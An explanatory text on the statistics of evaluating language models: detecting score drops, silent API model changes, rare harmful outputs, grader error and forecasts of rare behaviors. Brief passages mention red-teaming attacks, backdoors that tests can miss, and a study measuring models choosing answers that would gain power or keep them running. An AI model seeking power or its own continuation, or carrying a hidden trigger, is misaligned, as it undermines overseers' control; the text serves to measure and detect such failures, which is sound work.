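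Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the list at or below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, provided that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses it to study individual prompt edits. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for prompt lines that deserve a closer look, where a few false leads are acceptable. Holm's method is better when a single false alarm would block a release.

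Holm's correction for multiple comparisons can decide whether a difference is statistically significant. The public comparison in *evalci* covers nine models on MMLU, or 36 pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points, and two other pairs of adjacently ranked models differed by 1.0 and 1.3 points. The unpaired formula gives each of these gaps a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.03, but after Holm's correction all three p-values are 0.065.

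This protection reduces power. As Kotawala notes, a stricter threshold goes directly into the sample-size formula. A tester who runs ten tests and wants 80% power to detect a 3-point drop at Holm's strictest threshold needs about 2,370 items per test instead of 1,400.

### Confirming a drop on fresh items

Neither correction removes the overestimate that comes from picking out a drop because it was large. Suppose a prompt line truly lowers scores by 1 point on each of ten 500-item tests. The largest of the ten measured drops will average about 3.8 points. If Anthropic noticed the length limit because one test out of many stood out, the limit may well lower scores on that kind of task by less than 3%.

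The remedy is to compare the prompt with and without the suspected line on new items of the same kind. This is a single comparison chosen in advance, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies and selection no longer inflates the estimate. New answers to the old items would remove the effect of chance in the earlier answers, but would not show whether the drop extends to other tasks.

The confirmation should use the full prompt that customers will receive. Anthropic reports that the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. A line's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt, so testing each line by itself could miss the problem.

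### When a fault affects only some requests

Large, well-chosen tests can still miss a fault that affects few requests. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to learn-anthropic's *a postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's report, this affected 0.8% of the model's requests from August 5 until August 29, when a change in how the system distributed traffic made it much more common. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* also reports.

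A partial fault changes the average score by

share of requests affected × change in success on those requests

Anthropic did not publish how much the fault lowered success on the affected requests. Suppose it lowered success from 80% to 60%. At first, the average would fall by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 points, and a paired test would need about 490,000 items to detect the drop with 80% power. In the worst hour, the average would fall by 3.2 points, and about 1,230 items would be enough. The share of requests affected had grown twentyfold, which cut the required number of items by a factor of 400.

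The effect on a test score may be small even for affected requests. Anthropic explained that its evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted by Willison in *Anthropic*, 2025). A programming agent that makes an error and then fixes it still passes the test, but the user has lost time.

Some users had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server. One user could therefore have a whole session of poor answers while another noticed nothing. The other two faults affected different models on different dates, which made the mix of complaints more confusing. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

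Comparing the affected requests with the rest avoids the dilution. In the invented example, about 80 graded requests from each group of servers would be enough to detect the fall from 80% to 60% with 80% power. Even when only 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, 10,000 requests include about 80 misrouted ones. But the engineers can split the data this way only if they suspect the servers, and they need answers they can grade. Anthropic's privacy rules limited their access to users' conversations.

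Engineers who know what triggers a fault can also limit their tests to those conditions. The spring 2026 bug that erased Claude's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test without such a pause would never trigger it. Even a test with the pause could miss it, because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic missed the bug even when testing the version that customers had.

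## Detecting an unannounced change behind an API

Customers can't compare a provider's servers, as Anthropic's engineers could once they suspected a fault. Most customers reach a model through an API, an interface that takes a model name and a prompt and returns an answer. The provider can change the weights, the hidden instructions or the hardware without changing the name.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) looked for an unannounced change in a dated version of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI still offered under the same name a year later. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, Facchini used identical prompts to ask the model how much to invest in a startup, varying the founder's gender, origin and university. Each round took 5,400 calls. Tested jointly, the nine measured effects of the founder's background differed between the rounds (p = 0.005). None differed significantly on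 its own after Facchini clustered answers by founder name and corrected for nine tests. The model's behavior had probably changed, but 10,800 calls were not enough to establish which effects had changed.

### Why test scores are an expensive alarm

Detecting whether a model has changed at all takes far fewer calls than detecting a small change in its score. By Wang's rule and the sample-size formula, detecting a 1-point change in a score near 80% takes about 12,600 items. Grading discards everything about each answer except whether it is right.

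The alternative is to compare output distributions, meaning the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. A change to the weights usually shifts these probabilities slightly on almost every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on programming examples and detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages.

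Their test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

distance = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If the model has not changed, old answers resemble new ones about as much as they resemble each other, so the distance between the two sets is close to zero. To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle the old and new answers together many times and calculate the fraction of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

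With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the test had a median power of 77% against models that had been compressed or given a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one company. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

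### One token per request

Each of those audits cost less than a dollar, which is cheap for a single check but not for hourly checks of many models. Some APIs provide much more information by returning the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable next tokens. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 50% becomes −0.69.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token and record its log-probability and those of its rivals. The values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, mostly because of rounding, so the method compares averages over several requests:

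S = (1/m) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the old and new samples, and m is the number of distinct tokens across both samples. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list. Shuffling the replies gives the p-value, as before.

A few requests can be enough to detect a change if the API returns log-probabilities. Suppose a token's log-probability fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a change raises it by 0.1, which moves a probability of 50% to about 55%. The sample-size formula gives 7.85 × (0.05² + 0.05²)/0.1², or about 4, so roughly four requests before the change and four after it give 80% power. A customer who saw only the chosen token would need about 1,500 requests before and 1,500 after.

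To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps of one example each, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models and compared three detection methods, giving each method ten answers per prompt from the original and ten from the altered copy. They scored the methods by AUC, the chance that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one.

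| Method | Requests per comparison | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 20 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing | 500 | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 2,000 | 0.88 | $332 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour, so collecting ten new answers to a prompt takes ten hours. The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of Model Equality Testing. Like the other methods, it had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA's first step changed one model's weights about 3,000 times less than the first step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

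The MMLU questions detected changes better than expected from the argument against test scores, and the confidence intervals for their AUC and the log-probability AUC overlap. One likely reason is that this version compares accuracy question by question, so gains on some questions don't cancel losses on others. It still needed a hundred times as many requests as the log-probability method.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

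### When the provider hides the probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks impossible there.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using border inputs, which are prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most probable. At temperature 0, rounding determines which of the two the model returns. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which only one token appears. To find border inputs, the customer sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer.

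Each later check samples five border inputs three times each. If the top two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model returns the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. If the inputs are independent, this happens on all five in only about 1 in 1,000 checks, so seeing it is strong evidence that the model has changed.

On an expanded TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The search for border inputs failed on about a fifth of 131 endpoints, including two that hide the model's reasoning and therefore its first token.

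### Looking every day

A customer who runs a test at the 5% level every day can expect about 18 false alarms in a year when the model doesn't change (365 × 0.05). If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first two weeks is just over one half.

Hourly checks increase the number of false alarms. The log-probability monitoring totals almost 43 years across all endpoints, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A 5% threshold would have flagged nearly 19,000 of them by chance. Chauvin and colleagues therefore flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This should exclude nearly all false alarms, but it also misses small changes, and nobody has calculated its error rate.

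*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested the common practice of re-running a significance test at the 5% level on the latest data after every new observation. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Holm's method corrects a fixed list of tests, but monitoring can continue indefinitely. The customer could divide the 5% false-alarm probability evenly among a year's 365 daily tests. Each test would then need about 2.8 times as many queries as an uncorrected test for the same power, and the tests would not combine weak evidence from several days.

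### Evidence as a bet

A sequential test lets the customer check for a change after every answer while keeping the overall false alarm rate fixed. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose the old version followed a required format in 90% of its answers, and the customer fears a fall to 80%. The customer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and checks the format of each answer. The stake is then multiplied by the probability of that outcome at the feared rate divided by its probability at the old rate. A correct format multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, because the average factor is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × 2 = 1.

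The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. The chance that a fair bet ever turns 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the customer looks. This result is called Ville's inequality. If more than 5% of bettors could reach 20 and then stop, bettors as a whole would end up with more on average than they had staked, and the bet would not be fair.

The table follows the bet with ten answers a day.

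| Day | Failures in ten answers | Day's factor | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.51 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.51 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.51 | 32 |

No single day's results stand out, but the stake passes 20 on the sixth day. If the rate really has fallen to 80%, the alarm goes off after about 75 answers on average. A one-time test with 80% power to detect the same drop needs about 70, but the customer can look at its result only once. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off between false alarms and delay. In this example, raising the threshold from 20 to 100 would cut the chance of a false alarm to 1% but lengthen the average delay to about 110 answers.

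This bet works badly if the change comes late, because the stake shrinks while the model is unchanged. After 100 unchanged days, the stake would typically be around 10⁻¹⁶, and the customer would need about 90 more days to notice a fall to 80%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) combines bets that start at different times. If the customer puts 1/365 of the original stake on a new bet each day, the bet that starts just after the change takes about 20 days to trigger the alarm. The chance of a false alarm during the year is still at most 5%.

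### Betting on a behavior score

The format example requires a known old rate and a guess at the new one. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, need neither. In their test, a reference model and the current model answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates a behavior, such as the toxicity of each answer, from 0 to 1. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier answers which scores have become more or less common. For each new prompt, the test multiplies the stake by

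(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε

where b is the reference model's score and b′ is the current model's. The network has to place its bet before it sees the new scores, so if the two models behave alike, the top line averages 1.

The tolerance ε is the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that the tester will accept. Dividing by e^ε ensures that the bet is no better than fair unless the true gap exceeds ε. When ε is zero, any difference in the distribution of scores counts as a change.

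Richter and colleagues tried the strict version on three models of 7 or 8 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned to remove their safety training. Even for the least altered copies of Llama 3, the test detected the change in almost 80% of trials within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered copies, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

For translation, the tolerance ε was the amount by which adding worked examples to the prompt changed Llama 3's scores. This is a sensible way to choose ε, since the number has no obvious meaning on its own. With that tolerance, the test detected a switch to Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, in nearly every trial after 100 prompts. The test can still miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

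### After the alarm

A proven change may be harmless. A new type of chip can flip individual answers without lowering accuracy, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers of the same model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to compression and differences in low-level software. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their HumanEval scores.

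Customers who mainly worry that a provider has swapped in a cheaper model can use a less sensitive test. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) compares two ways of scoring answers. Scores from the model's own token probabilities flagged a change of temperature in every session. Scores from a classifier trained to tell models apart flagged harmless changes 0% to 14% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% by chance alone. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions and raised no alarms in 16 unchanged controls, though 16 controls are too few to rule out a false alarm rate above 10%.

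A provider might also swap the model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model, since legitimate settings tend to shift all the answers together. Passing such tests does not prove that the provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, notes that Model Equality Testing covers only the prompts in the sample.

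An alarm is therefore a reason to run a larger behavioral test, but it does little to predict the result. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend grouping that test by risk, for example into login code and strictly formatted output, and setting a required pass rate for each group. In their trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so random variation between answers could explain the failure equally well.

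If another model grades the answers, a change in scores may come from the grader. To check for this, Li has the grader regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Changes to the product can't affect those answers, so a shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones points to a change in the grader. When Li replaced one Gemini grader with another, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs.

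The customer has to prepare for the larger test before any alarm, because the old version may no longer exist afterwards. Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only one was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Once the old version is gone, a paired comparison can use only the answers already saved, so it helps to save several per item while that version is still running.

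## One failure in ten thousand: how many samples a rare behavior needs

Saved answers from an old version help only if they include the behavior being studied. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the next version does so 2 times in 10,000. At a billion answers a day, that means 200,000 harmful answers a day instead of 100,000. A tester who collects 1,000 answers from each version has about a 74% chance of finding no harmful answers from either.

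### What a clean test rules out

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below that. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The rule puts the whole 5% risk on one side, while the exact interval used for perfect AIME scores leaves 2.5% at each end, which gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n.

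For 1,000 clean answers, the upper bound is 30 in 10,000, far above both the old rate and the doubled one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound is zero when the sample contains no harmful answer, so it can't separate the two rates either.

Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 answers with no failures. But even a version with half that failure rate would give 30,000 answers without a failure only 22% of the time, so the test would usually reject it even though it should pass.

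Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence from a test with no failures by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at the higher failure rate divided by its probability at the lower one. For rates of 2 and 1 in 10,000, the ratio after n answers without a failure is (0.9998/0.9999)ⁿ. After 1,000 answers it is 0.90, so a tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher rate a 47.5% chance. It takes about 6,900 answers without a failure to halve the odds of the higher rate. A single failure among the 1,000 would be stronger evidence, multiplying those odds by 1.8.

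By Kaur's account, small safety tests can still be useful. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts without a failure, and AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that failed 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean result is even stronger evidence against that rate than a single failure would be.

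### How many answers show a doubling

For independent answers, the sample-size formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)²

With rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, this gives about 235,000 answers from each version. The table shows how the number falls for larger increases from the same starting rate.

| New rate per 10,000 | Answers per version for 80% power | Expected failures, old and new |
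|---|---|---|
| 2 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 8 and 24 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 1 and 11 |
| 100 | 800 | 0 and 8 |

Precision depends on the number of failures rather than the number of answers. Detecting a doubling always takes about 23.5 expected failures from the old version, so the number of answers needed is about 23.5/p₁, where p₁ is the old version's failure rate. That means 23,500 answers at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 23.5 million at 1 in a million.

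With few failures and the same number of answers from each version, the tester should use Kübler and colleagues' coin-toss test, counting failures instead of flips. Suppose the old version fails 10 times in 100,000 answers and the new one fails 20 times in 100,000. A fair coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 10% of the time, so the doubling in the observed rate is not significant. The smallest exact doubling with a p-value below 0.05 is 14 failures against 28.

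A company that acts only on statistically significant results would ignore an increase from 10 observed failures to 20, even though it suggests that failures have become more common. If the behavior is dangerous, a non-inferiority test is safer.

### When failures gather in a few prompts

These numbers assume that each answer is to a different prompt, drawn at random. Each prompt has its own elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behavior. The overall rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that much of the risk often comes from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

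Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 causes a failure 10% of the time and the rest never do. The overall failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. A tester who can collect 235,000 answers might give the model 235,000 different prompts, once each. The sample would contain about 235 risky prompts and produce about 24 failures.

If the tester instead runs each of 1,000 prompts 235 times, the sample contains one risky prompt on average. There is a 37% chance that it contains none, in which case none of the 235,000 answers fail. One risky prompt produces about 24 failures, and two produce about 47. So if the two versions answer different sets of prompts, the failure rate can appear to double just because one set contains an extra risky prompt. Using Lamberti's design effect for clusters, these 235,000 answers provide only as much information as about 9,600 independent ones.

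The n in the 3/n bound should therefore be the number of prompts. If a model answers 1,000 prompts 235 times each without a failure, it could still fail every time on as many as 3 in 1,000 of all prompts.

Testing both versions on the same prompts helps when they fail on the same ones. If the sample contains one risky prompt, and the old version fails on it 10% of the time and the new version 20%, 235 answers to it from each version will probably show the difference, but only for that prompt. If the overall failure rate has doubled because new kinds of prompt now cause failures, the tester has to find those prompts first.

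Testers who know which prompts are risky can concentrate on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model mishandled a tenth of those, the failure rate across all messages would be 1 in 100,000. OpenAI therefore tests new versions on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 27% of them and the October version in 92%, a difference far too large to be sampling noise.

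Such a test shows that the new version handles difficult conversations better, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, as OpenAI points out. OpenAI separately estimates that failures in challenging mental health conversations fell by 65% in real traffic, but gives no counts or error bars.

Kaur adds that in red-teaming, where people or programs try to provoke harmful answers, an attack is a good test only if it succeeds more often against unsafe models than safe ones. In one invented example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model resists the attack once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model gives no such evidence, despite its high success rate.

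### A grader that is wrong once in a hundred

Having people read 470,000 answers is expensive, so testers usually have another model grade them. Suppose this grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows what it would flag in a million answers from each version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 90 | 180 |
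| Harmless answers flagged | 9,999 | 9,998 |
| Total flagged | 10,089 | 10,178 |

More than 98% of the flags are false. The totals differ by 89, but the standard error of that difference is about 142, so even a million answers from each version would not be enough to detect the doubling. OpenAI compares its detection problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

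A standard correction exists. If θ is the true rate, r the share of harmful answers the grader catches and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, then the flagged share s is

s = rθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (s − f)/(r − f)

With the exact error rates, the old version's flagged share of 1.0089% gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000. But a tester who believed that f was 0.99% instead of 1%, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point, would get 2.1 in 10,000, more than double the true rate. A tester who believed it was 1.02% would get a negative rate.

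Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. They estimate these rates from answers that people have also labeled. In the notation used here, their formula for the standard error is

SE(θ) = √(s(1 − s)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/h₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/h₁)/(r − f)

where n is the number of graded answers, h₀ the number of harmless answers that people labeled and h₁ the number of harmful ones. When θ is tiny, the last term almost vanishes, so it hardly matters how well the tester knows r. The middle term dominates. With 1,000 hand-labeled harmless answers, it alone produces a standard error of 35 in 10,000, however many answers the grader marks.

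Reducing that error to 0.2 in 10,000, a fifth of the old rate, would take about 31 million hand-labeled harmless answers. Counting the failures by hand would take far fewer labels. The correction is much more useful for common outcomes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the grader marks 30% of answers correct, and about 200 labeled answers are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide.

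Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a similar calculation to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. One of their simulations uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the grader. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, the same label counts would give a passing mark of about −0.6%, so no model could pass even if the grader flagged nothing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many from a grader. Limits on how bad the grader can be would help here only if they fixed f to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

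We can compare two versions without knowing f if it is exactly the same for both, because it cancels in the subtraction. The false flags still add noise, so detecting the doubling takes about 20 million answers from each version instead of 235,000. Even a tiny difference in f could be mistaken for a doubling. If a change of style led the grader to flag 1.01% of the new version's harmless answers instead of 1%, the share of answers flagged would rise slightly more than it would from a real doubling.

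A grader can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI graders mark two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Fiedler measures a grader's quality with J, the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. One grader had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before using one set for both. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses, that again requires millions of labels.

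Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, face the same problem at Pinterest, where a model labels a daily sample of posts. They adjust the labeling prompt mainly to avoid false flags, and apply the correction once the false-flag rate f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or about 1 in 100,000 for a behavior measured at 1 in 10,000. When the measured rate jumps, they rerun the model on the same posts and send the most influential flagged ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

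Checking every flagged answer by hand is the most practical solution for rare behaviors. With the grader described above, a tester would need about 262,000 answers from each version, slightly more than before because the grader misses a tenth of the failures. The grader would flag about 5,300 answers across both versions, few enough for people to read.

The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, each version gains about 26 false failures, compared with the old version's 24 real ones, and the number of answers needed rises to about 455,000 per version. On difficult mental health conversations, the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Reviewers should also not know which version wrote an answer, so that any mistakes affect both versions equally.

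### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures without needing to observe any. They measure how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts to a much larger number of prompts.

The main experiments used one specific harmful text for each topic and calculated the probability that the model would produce it in reply to each prompt. This calculation takes one pass through the model and works even for probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. The prompts asked for dangerous information that the models should refuse to give. Another model generated roughly 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

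The method converts each elicitation probability e into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln e)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. Results from the theory of extreme values suggest that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The score that one prompt in n will exceed is then −(ln n + b)/a, and inverting the first formula converts that score back into a probability.

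Suppose, as an invented example, that a test of 1,000 prompts gives a straight line on which one prompt in 100 exceeds an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 exceeds 1 in 10,000. The exponent of the probability shrinks from −6 to −4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts.

| One prompt in | Elicitation probability exceeded | Basis |
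|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | forecast |

All 1,000 test prompts would probably look safe if the model answered each once. The forecast for a million prompts is that one of them would have about a 6.5% chance of producing the harmful text.

Jones and colleagues use such a line to forecast the risk of the worst prompt, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once. That last chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

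### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts was to elicit the behavior. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

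Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten. The 86% applies to forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, while the 72% covers all combinations of sizes.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline (a factor of about 250). If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by well over three orders of magnitude on average. Some of these misses matter little in practice, since the true probabilities in the experiment went down to about 10⁻⁴⁰. The average error was 0.68 orders of magnitude smaller when the test used 1,000 prompts instead of 100.

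Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability were more accurate, with an average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 6), compared with 3.7 for the baseline. These figures are more relevant to a tester interested in rates. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many separate test sets, the error fell to a factor of about 2.4, but that takes many times more prompts.

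The method also worked on multiple-choice questions in which one answer would give the model more power or keep it running. The prompts differed in the role they assigned the model, such as assisting a sales team. The average error for the worst prompt was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

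One weakness of the main experiments is that the model could give the same dangerous information in other words, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and searched them for a key term. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But this task was easier, because 500 answers are too few to measure probabilities much below 1 in 500, which leaves less room for large errors.

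### Comparing the forecasts for two versions

Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten can reveal a hundredfold change in a behavior's rate, but they are useless for detecting a doubling. Suppose a tester makes one such forecast for the old version and one for the new. If the true rate has doubled, the forecasts could show anything from a fiftyfold fall to a two-hundredfold rise. If it has grown a hundredfold, the new version's forecast cannot be lower than the old one's.

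Even that is optimistic. If each version's forecast has a 72% chance of being within a factor of ten and the errors are independent, both forecasts will be that accurate only about half the time. Using the same prompts for both versions might make some of the errors cancel.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack prompts. On a fixed budget, the tester could buy many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast identified the option with the riskier worst prompt 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time. Relying on a single pair of forecasts can therefore lead to the wrong choice even when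 the difference is more than a hundredfold.

About 800 answers from each version are enough to detect a hundredfold increase from a rate of 1 in 10,000, so a forecast is unnecessary. Forecasting is more useful for much rarer behaviors. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 by counting failures would take about 800,000 answers from each version, while a forecast might need only 1,000 prompts.

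### Prompts that the test never included

Jones and colleagues warn that the forecast is sensitive to which prompts are in the test, because it relies on only ten scores. If the test is small, those scores may also not be extreme enough for the straight line to hold. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and their method gives no error bars.

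The largest assumption in these sample-size calculations is that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Attackers adapt to a model's defenses, and customers find new uses for a more capable version. Developers can draw test prompts from past use, but an upgrade can change what people ask.

Even with a single source, a test can easily miss a rare kind of prompt. If one kind makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, about 90% of 1,000-prompt tests will contain none of it, but 100,000 prompts in real use will contain about ten. If that kind is much riskier than the rest, the line fitted to the other prompts will be far too low.

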